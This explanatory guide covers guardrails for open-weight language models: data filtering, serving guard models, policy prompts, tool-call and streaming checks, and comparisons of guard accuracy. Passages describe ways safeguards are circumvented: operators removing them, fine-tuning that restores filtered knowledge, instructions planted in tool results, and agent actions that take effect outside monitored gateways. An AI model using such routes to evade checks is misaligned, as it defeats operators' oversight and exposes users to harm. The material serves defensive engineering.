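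Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands. One group trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and a third compresses it and posts the result. Each step gives someone a chance to introduce harmful behaviour, including a hidden backdoor, and makes it harder to say who is responsible. The bicycle shop can avoid some of this risk by downloading the developer's original files, but if its hardware can't run them, it may need a compressed version made by someone else.

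The most important drawback of open weights, which Casper and colleagues stress, is that whoever runs the model can switch off any external guardrail, from a simple word filter to the most accurate probe. How much this matters depends on who runs it.

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop wants to protect the shop from its customers. The customers type into a chat box and have no access to the computer that runs the checks. The owner can turn the checks off but has no reason to, so this ability is not a flaw in the checks. The main danger is that a customer finds wording that gets past a check. How likely that is depends on how accurate the guard is, and closed services have the same problem.

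A careless owner is in a worse position and can end up unprotected without anyone attacking the system. They may never install a guardrail, or may turn one off after too many false alarms and forget about it. They may update the main model without checking the probe's threshold, or set a slow check to fail open and not notice that it has stopped working. A closed service would give this owner a default filter that someone else maintains. A host can do the same for an open-weight model, but on the owner's own machine the protection depends on the owner maintaining it.

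A hostile operator will leave out the guardrails and can also remove the model's built-in safeguards. With a closed service, they would have to keep getting past the company's filters without losing their account. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

François and colleagues would reply that they were trying to prevent accidents by well-meaning developers and low-skill misuse, not to stop this person. Their work is mainly about general-purpose systems, which they compare to hammers that people can misuse deliberately or through carelessness. They compare a system to a weapon if it was built to cause harm. They also point to harms that involve no malice, such as faulty translations at a border or made-up material in legal filings.

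This reply works well for the first two owners. The one worried about customers needs better guardrails, and the careless one needs guardrails that are easy to install and hard to forget. It works less well for low-skill misuse, which can happen on someone else's system or on the misuser's own. An unskilled customer of the bicycle shop faces whatever checks the shop has installed, but an unskilled person who downloads the model faces none, because leaving out a filter takes no skill. External guardrails can therefore stop a lot of low-skill misuse of other people's systems, but very little misuse by people who run the model themselves.

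### Protection that stays in the weights

A protection only works against a hostile operator if it is part of the model and hard to remove. Filtering the training data is one promising method because it leaves no hidden ability for someone to unlock.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid working with dangerous information, they used a public set of questions about related but harmless biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got the unfiltered text and the others got filtered versions.

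Their filter had two stages. The first looked for technical terms on a blocklist and let any document with fewer than two of them into the training data, which cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then removed those of the remaining documents that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main training set.

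The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology questions. In one format, where they couldn't compare possible answers, they did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have generally failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

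Operators who fine-tune a filtered model for a harmless purpose may also be less likely to undo its protection by accident. When the researchers continued training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with biology, a leading safeguard of the kind added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not regain knowledge of the dangerous topics.

But the method has serious limits. The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous information well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that if a model can find the passage with a search tool, a person could probably find it too, so the model may not add much danger then.

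An attacker could also train for longer. The full attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think finding good training material may be harder. The set of biology documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous set would take more expertise.

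It's also unclear how well the results carry over to other models and harms. The models were small, weren't trained as chat assistants, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions about stand-in topics. Casper and colleagues report that another team tried a version of data filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They also doubt that developers can easily remove knowledge of hacking without removing the knowledge people need to defend against it.

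Filtering training data seems to do little about toxic language or a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents. Most of the bicycle shop's problems, such as a model approving a fraudulent refund or giving out a customer's address, don't require rare knowledge either. Only the model's developer could have filtered the training data in any case, so the shop still needs its own guardrail.

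## Putting a guardrail around a downloaded model, step by step

Adding a text guardrail to a downloaded model is mostly ordinary computer work, with a little machine learning and a surprising amount of careful writing. In an invented example, a small health charity runs a chat model with 8 billion parameters on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. People ask it about medicines, symptoms and the charity's services, and the charity wants to check both their questions and the model's answers. The work has nine steps.

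| Step | Main skill |
|---|---|
| Serve the main model | Using a command line |
| Choose and serve a guard model | Using a command line, plus machine-learning engineering if memory is short |
| Write the policy | Policy writing and knowledge of the subject |
| Connect the checks | Web programming |
| Read the label | Web programming |
| Block, rewrite or escalate | Policy writing to decide, web programming to carry it out |
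| Log | Web programming and some knowledge of data protection |
| Test | Policy writing and simple statistics |
| Update | Using a command line |

A professional web developer could probably do all the technical steps, but would need help with the policy from somebody who knows about medicines. The charity would need a machine-learning engineer mainly if it wanted to train its own classifier or fit a large guard model onto its graphics card.

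### Serving the main model

"Serving" a model means loading it into memory and giving it an address where other programs can send text. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard lists two commands for doing this with vLLM, one to install the software and one to download the model and start the server. Ollama needs only one command. The same commands work for most main models if the operator changes the model name.

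A typical mistake is to leave the main model's address open to the internet. Anyone who finds it can then send questions to the model without going through the guard. ROOST's *Setup Guide* for Osprey, its moderation software, warns that this can happen by accident because some common firewalls do not block connections opened by Docker, a popular program for running servers.

### Making room for a guard

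The charity's main model has 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 16 GB, which leaves 8 GB free on the card.

Some of that has to serve as working memory. While generating text, a model stores numbers for every token in the conversation to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3.1 8B this takes about 0.13 MB per token, so four conversations of 4,000 tokens each need about 2.1 GB. The guard's own working memory needs nearly 1 GB more, bringing the total to 3 GB and leaving about 5 GB for the guard's files.

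| Guard's parameters | Files at 16 bits | Files at 8 bits | Files at about 4 bits | Fits in 5 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.4 GB | Yes |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2.5 GB | At 8 or 4 bits |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 5.0 GB | Borderline at 4 bits |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 12.6 GB | No |

The 4-bit column uses 0.63 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5 because 4-bit files usually keep some numbers at higher precision. The 9.24-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 GB on Ollama, which is about 0.63 bytes per parameter.

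The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion parameters, so it only fits if the charity quantises the main model too. At about 4 bits, the main model takes 5 GB, which brings the total to 5 + 12.6 + 3 = 20.6 GB. The main model's answers would be slightly worse, but the charity could check them better. It could also buy a second card, or rent the guard from a host and give up some privacy.

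The main model can also be used as its own guard. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* includes a sample prompt for a general-purpose model, with a short company policy and a yes-or-no question about whether a message should be blocked. This needs no second model, but wording that tricks the main model when it answers may also trick it when it checks messages.

The usual mistake at this step is to start both models with the default settings. vLLM normally reserves about 90% of the GPU's memory for one model, so the second fails to start until someone sets a memory limit for each.

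### Small guards and ordinary processors

Quantising a guard saves memory but doesn't necessarily make it faster. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) ran 100 attack prompts through several models on a 24 GB card. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 33 of the prompts and took 0.173 seconds for each. An 8-bit version flagged 28 and took 0.422 seconds for each.

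They conclude that quantisation is a poor strategy for security, which seems too strong, because a difference of five prompts could easily be chance. They also asked every model "is this prompt safe or not?", whereas Llama Guard expects a template listing 14 categories of harm, so their wording may have worsened the results for both versions. The slowdown is harder to dismiss because some 8-bit software spends extra time converting numbers during each calculation. The charity should therefore time a quantised guard on its own card before relying on it.

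A different design can save much more time. Most guard models generate their verdict one token at a time, as chat models do. GLiGuard, a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters, takes the text and a list of possible labels and scores every label in a single pass. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed the model against larger guards on one A100, an expensive data-centre card.

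| Guard | Time for 64 tokens | Time for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 85 ms | 314 ms |

Halving the size of Qwen3Guard saved almost no time. The much larger ShieldGemma was faster than either version because it writes only "Yes" or "No", so the length of the verdict mattered more here than the size of the model. In batches of four, GLiGuard processed 133 texts per second, compared with 8.2 for the larger version of Qwen3Guard.

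In tests by Zaratiana and colleagues at Fastino Labs, the company that built GLiGuard, it was nearly as accurate as the best large guards. They report F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harm or flags harmless text. GLiGuard averaged 87.7 on prompts, against 89.4 for the best guard, and 82.7 on answers, against 84.1.

GLiGuard has a weakness that the averages don't show. On a set of answers that includes harmless ones resembling harmful ones, it scored 74.3, while the larger Qwen3Guard scored 92.1. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem for future work. This would matter to a health charity, because people who write to one often use words like "overdose" and "injection".

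A guard can also run partly on an ordinary processor, which leaves the graphics card free for the main model. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for questions about Chinese law and corporate compliance. A small classifier based largely on word counts runs on a normal server processor. If its confidence is at least 70%, the system uses its classification. Otherwise, the system sends the question to a 322-million-parameter model on an AI accelerator.

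In a live test of 130 questions, the system got 129 right. The ordinary processor handled 123 of the questions in about 39 milliseconds each, and the other seven took about 89 milliseconds. On a larger test of 607 questions, the word-count classifier alone was 95.4% accurate and the accelerator model was 98.9% accurate.

Chen had more than 3,500 labelled questions from this field, and the results did not carry over to other fields. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, the word-count classifier was right 53% of the time and the best version of the accelerator model 65%. About two-thirds of those questions were harmless, so calling them all safe would have scored 67%. A downloaded guard is therefore a better start for the charity, and a processor-based guard becomes a realistic goal once it has labelled a few thousand of its own messages.

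### Writing the policy

The charity worries most that the model will tell somebody to change their medication. Guards with a fixed list of harms may not cover this well, because such an answer can be polite, well meant and legal. Suppose the charity therefore quantises its main model and installs gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI advises dividing a policy prompt into four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and examples close to the boundary. Early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. A very short policy lacks detail, and a very long one can confuse the model. A short policy for the charity might look like this:

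```
# PERSONAL MEDICINE ADVICE

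## INSTRUCTIONS
Classify TEXT, which contains a question and sometimes an answer.
Return exactly one character: 0, 1 or 2. Do not explain.

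## DEFINITIONS
Personal advice: telling the person who asked to start, stop,
skip or change a medicine.
General information: facts that a printed leaflet gives to
every patient.
Emergency: a person may already have taken too much, or is in
immediate danger.

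## CRITERIA
2 (ESCALATE): the question describes an emergency.
1 (VIOLATES): an answer gives personal advice.
0 (SAFE): everything else, including general information and
advice to ask a pharmacist or doctor.
If two labels apply, return the higher number.

Return exactly one character: 0, 1 or 2. Do not explain.

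## EXAMPLES
The leaflet says to take these tablets with food. = 0
Please ask your pharmacist before you stop taking them. = 0
With readings like yours, take two tablets instead of one. = 1
You can skip it while you are on antibiotics. = 1
My son has just swallowed some of my tablets. = 2
```

The output instruction appears twice because OpenAI recommends stating it near the top and again before the examples. It should specify exactly what to output, down to the number of characters. OpenAI also advises writers to say which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to avoid ambiguous words like "generally" and "usually".

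This policy is still too short. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller to take and the main model replies, "Most adults take one tablet every six hours." A programmer or the guard could classify that reply as either general information or personal advice. A pharmacist needs to decide which it is, then add the case to the examples. Leaving such decisions to whoever is writing the policy is probably the most common mistake at this step.

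A single character gives a quick result but no explanation. The charity could instead ask for the label, the rule that applied and a sentence or two of reasoning. OpenAI says requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully. The explanation would be especially helpful during testing, when staff need to see why a harmless answer got a 1.

The charity may later want rules about abuse, privacy and misleading fundraising claims. It can put several policies in one prompt, but OpenAI found that each addition causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". Running a separate check for each policy avoids this but takes more computing time. If the charity combines them, OpenAI suggests cutting each policy to between 300 and 600 tokens.

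OpenAI recommends that operators put a classifier that needs little compute in front of the reasoning guard, as it does itself. The classifier should miss as little as possible, even if it passes many harmless messages to the guard. The charity's classifier has to recognise messages about medicines rather than harmful messages, because an ordinary harm filter would not pass on "Can I take two instead of one?" A list of medicine names would also miss that question unless the program searched earlier messages in the conversation.

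### Connecting the checks

The charity's website now sends each question to the main model and displays the reply. The programmer has to add two calls, one to check the question and one to check the answer. They can write these calls themselves or use a framework. With NeMo Guardrails, they list the guard's address and the checks to run in a configuration file, as NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* shows for a guard served with vLLM. According to NVIDIA's *Overview of the NeMo Guardrails Toolkit*, the framework can also run as a server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. If the website already uses this format, the programmer may have to change little more than the address it sends requests to.

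A common mistake is formatting the prompt incorrectly. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy goes in the system message (the field for standing instructions) and the text to check goes in the user message. vLLM's chat interface then converts both into the layout the model was trained on. If a programmer instead joins the policy and the text into one block of plain text and sends it through a lower-level interface, the guard will still reply, and the reply may look right, but the programmer has no reason to trust it.

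The program also has to send the guard the question along with the answer, which is easy to forget. For example, "Yes, that should be fine" is harmless if the question was about parking but dangerous if it was about doubling a dose.

The company Mozilla.ai offers a free Python library, any-guardrail, that handles many of these differences. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that the library prepares the input and interprets the output for each guard, so a programmer can switch guards by changing the guard's name and a few settings. This still takes a few lines of Python, though some other tools need no programming.

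### Reading the label

The program now has to use the guard model's output to allow or block the message, and small errors here can disable the whole guardrail. For instance, Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe". A program that allows a message whenever the output contains "safe" will allow every message, because "unsafe" also contains "safe".

Gpt-oss-safeguard returns its reasoning separately from its final label, and the program should read only the label. If a programmer expecting a one-character label limited the reply to ten tokens, the model would use them up on reasoning before it reached the label. OpenAI recommends setting no limit if possible and choosing low reasoning effort when speed matters.

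Sooner or later a reply will contain no readable label. Mozilla.ai's library treats such a reply as a violation and records that it could not find a verdict, according to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. In their test, Shahin and Alsmadi instead counted every reply without the word "unsafe" as "safe", and limited replies to ten tokens. Two base models, which had no training in following instructions, scored zero out of 100. Those scores may reflect how the models phrased their replies more than whether they could recognise an attack. On a live website, the same rule would let through every message whose label the program failed to read.

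Blocking when the label is missing is safer, but a crashed guard then blocks everyone. The program should therefore distinguish a refusal from a breakdown. One of NeMo Guardrails' engines shows a different message for each, so the website can retry only the messages that hit a technical failure.

To make gpt-oss-safeguard stricter, the charity would have to change the policy's wording or the reasoning effort and test again. It can't move a threshold, because Mozilla.ai's library returns a verdict without a probability.

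### Blocking, rewriting and escalating

Under the charity's policy, the website continues as normal after a 0. After a 1, the program can replace the answer with a fixed message that suggests asking a pharmacist, or have the main model try again without giving personal advice. A rewritten answer needs another check, and the program should stop after one or two attempts so the user isn't left waiting.

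For a 2, the website should show emergency numbers at once, even when nobody is on duty. If someone is on duty, it should also alert them.

Different flags need different responses. The default message for a blocked question in NVIDIA's agent software is "I cannot process this request due to content policy." Somebody whose child has just swallowed tablets needs a more helpful reply. A web programmer can set up the software to send one, but someone who knows how the charity handles emergencies has to decide what it should say.

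Rewriting can also fail without anyone noticing. If a check masks a phone number and returns the altered text, NVIDIA's agent software discards the change and continues with the original, because altering the agent's internal record could make it inconsistent. An operator who had tested the masking rule only by itself would think the number was hidden.

### Why streamed answers are harder to check

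If the charity's website shows an answer while the model is still writing it, the guard has to check the answer before it is complete. NeMo Guardrails checks it in pieces. By default, each check covers 200 new tokens and repeats the 50 before them, so that a sentence split between two pieces still makes sense. A 600-token answer gets three checks, covering tokens 1 to 200, 151 to 400, and 351 to 600. If the answer begins "Doctors warn against all of the following" and the list comes at the end, the last check includes the list without the warning and may flag it as bad advice. The guard can also miss dangerous content that is split between two pieces that each look harmless.

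The default order is a bigger problem for the charity because the user receives each piece before the check runs, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If the check finds a violation, the stream stops with an error, but the user already has the text, and 200 tokens is enough to contain a wrong dose.

The operator can change one setting so that the user sees nothing until the model has written 200 tokens and the guard has approved them. At 50 tokens per second, that takes four seconds plus the guard's checking time. Smaller pieces appear sooner but need more checks, each with less context. Since the charity's answers are fairly short, it would probably do better to turn streaming off and check each complete answer.

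### Why tool calls can bypass a text filter

Suppose the charity later turns its model into an agent that can send reminder e-mails and look up appointments. To send an e-mail, the model produces a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient's address and the message. This request goes in a separate field from the text meant for the user. That text is often empty, so a filter applied only to it may have nothing to check.

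NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* documentation gives the example of an e-mail whose body contains a Social Security number. The framework's text checks do not inspect that body, and they may also wrongly flag the empty text. As a workaround, NVIDIA suggests switching off output checks for agents that use tools, which stops the false alarms but also leaves the agent's final answer to the user unchecked.

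NVIDIA has an experimental engine that does check tool calls. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, it confirms that the model has requested a permitted tool and that the arguments have the right form. It would block a call to a tool the charity never declared, or an e-mail without an address. But it would allow an e-mail that sent one person's diagnosis to somebody else, because the address and the body would both have the right form. It also doesn't check the content of what a tool sends back, so instructions planted in a calendar entry could still reach the model.

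To close these gaps, the programmer can copy the arguments and results into ordinary text and send them to the guard. Fixed rules are better for some risks. For example, the program could refuse to send e-mail to any address except the one the user registered with.

If somebody misspells the name of a tool check in the configuration file, the software may fall back to an older engine and run none of the tool checks, with only a warning in the log. The charity should turn on the NVIDIA setting that stops the program with an error instead.

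Even a perfect check on tool calls covers only the actions that pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect, such as starting another program, writing a file or opening its own network connection. They ran 15 test actions and compared what several controls recorded with what the operating system recorded. One setup combined the agent program's own permission checks with a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. It checked every tool call, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

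A control deep in the operating system can in principle observe far more, but the one they tested also missed eight actions, including every tool call. Their test measured only whether a check took place, not whether it reached the right decision. The charity can avoid much of this difficulty by giving its agent few abilities, because an agent that can't run programs or open its own connections has fewer ways around the guard.

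### Logging, testing and updating

For each check, the charity should record the time, the label, the rule that applied, what the website did, and the versions of the models and policy, so that staff can work out why somebody got a particular answer. It should not save the full text of every conversation, because that would create a large store of private medical details. But keeping only flagged messages would make it impossible to find out what the guard had missed. A reasonable compromise is to keep flagged messages for a limited time, along with a small random sample of the others with names removed.

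To test the guardrail, staff first write or choose a set of examples, including bad advice in a friendly tone and harmless questions that use alarming words. The charity can use these to estimate the guardrail's error rates. OpenAI also suggests running a new policy on existing content before switching it on, to see what it would flag.

Operators often test only the guard and assume that the complete system works. Toyoda and colleagues tested the control before each experimental run by sending an action it had to refuse, and continued only after it had refused the action and recorded the refusal. The charity could do the same with a fixed test message every time the server restarts. This takes a few lines of code and would expose a misspelled check, a label that the program can't read, or a guard that never started.

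Updates need the same care. If the installation command always fetches the newest software, a routine restart can change how the system behaves. OpenAI's vLLM command avoids this by naming an exact version. The charity should change one component at a time, rerun its examples, and keep the old version in case the new one does worse. It should treat rewording the policy as an update too, because a small edit that fixes one false alarm can easily create others.

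Replacing the main model is easier with a text guard than with an activation probe, but the new model may phrase bad advice in ways the old examples don't cover.

### What the frameworks do and what they leave to the operator

NeMo Guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Osprey automate different parts of running checks. NeMo Guardrails manages the conversation between the user, the main model and the guards. Toyoda and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as a combination of three detectors, one each for jailbreaks, agent behaviour that departs from the stated goal, and insecure code. Osprey applies an organisation's rules to a stream of events, such as posts, logins and messages.

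| Framework | What it automates | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Running checks in order, calling guards, blocking messages, checking streamed answers in pieces | Choosing and serving guards, writing the policy, testing, checking the content of tool calls |
| LlamaFirewall | Running ready-made security detectors | Rules about the operator's own subject, such as medicine advice, and what happens after a detection |
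| Osprey | Applying rules to large numbers of events, recording what each rule did, searching past events | Supplying the detection models, writing rules, running several servers, reviewing difficult cases |

NeMo Guardrails is the closest fit for the charity. LlamaFirewall would be more useful if the charity built an agent that handled text from strangers, but the charity would still need the medicine policy.

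Osprey is designed for much bigger organisations. The chat platform Discord built it and donated it to ROOST. Shen reports in *Osprey 1.1.0* that it processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations like Discord and the social network Bluesky. Osprey can call gpt-oss-safeguard when simple rules can't settle a case, and record the category and reasoning the model returns. Following ROOST's setup instructions starts a message queue, two databases, a web interface and the rules engine, all of which somebody has to maintain.

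Writing rules for Osprey also takes skill, and Shen acknowledges that new teams need time to learn its rule language. In version 1.0, changing a rule meant submitting a code change for review. ROOST plans to let people manage rules without code, but as of May 2026 it had not hired any full-time engineers for its development team, so a small organisation should be cautious about relying on planned features. ROOST also offers Coop, a separate tool in which human moderators can review flagged material.

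The charity may not need a framework. Its chatbot makes two checks and has three possible responses, and a web programmer could write and understand the code for that. NeMo Guardrails would start to save effort once the charity added more guards or wanted to run several checks at the same time.

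## How accurate ready-made guard models are

Most makers of guard models publish test scores, but these are a poor guide to how well a guard will work on another organization's messages. The same guard can catch nearly all the harmful messages in one test and miss half of those in another. The health charity can use published comparisons to decide which guards to try, but it shouldn't trust a guard before testing it on the kind of messages the charity receives.

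### A comparison of 35 open guards

The broadest recent comparison is *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, September 2026), which tested 35 open guards on 44 datasets. It comes from HiveTraceLab, which makes guards itself. Across all the tests, the median false positive rate was about 23% and the median false negative rate about 22%. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false positives, because some of the datasets consist of harmless messages that sound harmful. The median guard flagged 58% of the messages in the hard part of one such dataset, OR-Bench.

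Oblakov and colleagues also compared 15 of the guards: the eleven with the best overall scores and four widely used ones. The table shows results for five of the 15 on a Russian test that HiveTraceLab wrote. Each pair of numbers is the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate. The disguised questions have changes such as random capitals, extra symbols or letters typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

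| Guard | Plain questions | Disguised questions | Answers | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6 billion parameters | 2% / 5% | 13% / 13% | 3% / 16% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 3% / 8% | 5% / 15% | 0% / 26% | 153 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 4% / 26% | 7% / 39% | 0% / 42% | 243 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 2% / 43% | 8% / 38% | 1% / 66% | 63 ms |
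| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 7% / 38% | 24% / 16% | 5% / 69% | 86 ms |

Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of the harmful plain questions but flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, so an operator who relied on user complaints would think it worked well. Llama Guard 4 caught more of the harmful questions when they were disguised, but its false positive rate also rose from 7% to 24%, so it was probably reacting to the strange spelling itself.

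The delays depend heavily on the setup. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 33 milliseconds instead of 14 when its makers ran it with different settings. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) processed messages in batches of eight and measured 29 milliseconds per message for Llama Guard 3, 62 for Llama Guard 4 and 64 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. These times are much shorter than those in the table, but the models rank in the same order.

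### Other languages and other kinds of text

Developers have trained and tested most guards mainly in English, and an operator who works in another language can't estimate a guard's accuracy by subtracting a few points from its English score. Oblakov and colleagues tested guards on the same 4,417 prompt injections in English and Russian. Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of them in English and 53% in Russian, and Llama Guard 3 caught 71% and 60%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did better in Russian, with 90% against 83% in English. On a separate set of harmful requests, WildGuard, a guard from 2024, caught 91% in English and 74% in Russian.

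Llama Guard's miss rate is high outside Russian too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares several guards on a different collection of tests, where Llama Guard 3 again had few false positives (5%) and many misses (35%). The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma was more extreme, with 4% false positives and 50% misses. WildGuard was more balanced, with 13% false positives and 11% misses.

In the same comparison, general-purpose models acting as moderators flagged, on average, 33% of harmless items and missed 18% of harmful ones. An operator who uses the main model as its own guard saves memory but may get more false alarms, although a better prompt might reduce them.

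All five guards in the table missed a larger share of harmful answers than of harmful plain questions. The test probably exaggerates this difference. It contained only 61 harmful answers, and the guards had to judge each one without seeing the question. On the English dataset Aegis 2.0, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did almost as well on answers as on questions, with F1 scores of 84 and 86, while Llama Guard 3 scored 64 on answers and 76 on questions.

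HiveTraceLab's own guard is the clearest example of why relying on one test is risky. On the answers its makers used during development, it flagged 4% of the harmless ones. On another Russian set, which they held back and tried only once, after finishing the guard, it flagged 40 of 71 harmless answers, or 56%. These answers were role-play replies to jailbreak attempts, and in 22 of the 40 the model had refused to help. If its makers couldn't predict this from their earlier tests, the charity is unlikely to predict how a guard will handle questions about medicines.

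### How far to trust the rankings

HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third of the 35 guards in a ranking by its own makers, Oblakov and colleagues. They wrote three of the 19 test groups and used them while developing the guard, and without those groups it ranks fifth. It caught 99.9% of the Russian prompt injections, but at least 27% of that test overlapped with its training data. Oblakov and colleagues disclose all this and say that the 99.9% is not an independent estimate. They also ran each guard only once, gave no margins of error for the comparison, and kept their own test sets private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the comparison.

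Guard models tend to do well in their makers' own comparisons. GLiGuard, a fast guard with 0.3 billion parameters, nearly matched the best large guards in its maker's tests but came sixteenth in HiveTraceLab's. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, their own guard came first.

A guard can also rank low overall because it has a narrow purpose. Llama Prompt Guard 2 came near the bottom of the 35, but it only checks for prompt injections and jailbreaks. The ranking uses the geometric mean of 19 group scores, so a guard that scores close to zero on a few groups ends up close to zero overall.

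Large differences that several teams find independently are more trustworthy. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 69 on requests, against 78 for WildGuard, which fits the other two comparisons. But one setting can still change the order. Qwen3Guard has a middle label for controversial messages, which the operator can count as unsafe or safe. When Liu and colleagues counted these messages as safe, the 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 76 to 84 on requests but fell from 81 to 79 on answers.

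### Whether guards follow an operator's own rules

These comparisons mostly test general ideas of harm, while the charity wants to stop its model from telling people to change their medication. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models apply rules that they receive at the time of use. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used 1,000 conversations on subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation came with three policies:

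- Level 0 has about 16 rules that can each be judged separately. Some are on the same topic as the conversation but don't apply to it.
- Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions, which brings the total to about 29. For example, an exception may excuse something that another rule forbids.
- Level 2 has about 33 rules, with the same kinds of exceptions and conditions, in the vocabulary of an invented policy system. A model can't fall back on familiar ideas of harm.

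Each model had to list every rule that the conversation broke, usually five to seven. The researchers tested ten general-purpose models and five guards that accept written policies. The table shows how often three of the models got the list exactly right when given the entire policy at once and when they checked one rule at a time.

| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
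| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54% | 35% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 48% | 52% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion, whole policy | 39% | 2% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion, one rule at a time | 47% | 42% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion, whole policy | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion, one rule at a time | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The Level 0 scores understate how accurately the models judge individual rules. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only about 37% of conversations (0.94^16 ≈ 0.37). The charity's medicine policy is short, so the guard has far fewer rules to misjudge.

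The fall at Level 1 is more worrying because real policies have many exceptions. Judging one rule at a time recovered much of the loss for both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. Part of the gain came because the researchers had already grouped each rule with the context that affected it. The charity could do the same by writing each exception directly under its rule. OpenAI's warning that combining policies reduces accuracy also supports separate checks, but a policy with 29 rules would need 29 checks for every message.

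More reasoning also helped, mainly on the harder levels. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high added 5.5 points at Level 1 and 14.5 at Level 2, on a more lenient score that gives credit for nearly correct lists. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model work through a task in steps, its exact score at Level 1 rose from 33% to 41%. Using this much reasoning on every chat message would be slow and expensive, but it might make sense for the few that are hard for an ordinary guard to classify.

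A common mistake was to match a keyword and ignore who was speaking. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had only reported, or even denied, as the chatbot's own view. A guard with this fault might flag "Some websites say you can double the dose, but don't" as advice to double the dose. The charity should include several such sentences in its tests.

Some guards that accept a written policy barely follow it. When judging one rule at a time, FlexGuard got 27% of the Level 0 lists right, DynaGuard got 7% and ShieldLM got none. Zhang and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how a trained moderator would score. AI models wrote the conversations and policies, but experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

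### Missed harm and false alarms

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues argued that stronger protection always blocks some harmless use, loses information or adds delay. Microsoft's Azure filter was nearly perfect on harmless messages that sounded harmful, but scored 0.01 out of 1 on one set of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.99 on the same attacks, but did worse than Azure on the harmless messages and took about eight seconds. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails that did well in their tests.

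Small, fast guards have since made the delay less of a problem. The trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones is harder to avoid. HiveTraceLab added training data in six rounds and repeatedly found that reducing one error on disguised requests increased the other.

As with the bicycle shop, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when harmful messages are rare. Suppose the charity receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 15%. The guard catches 85 harmful messages and misses 15. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so only 85 of its 580 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

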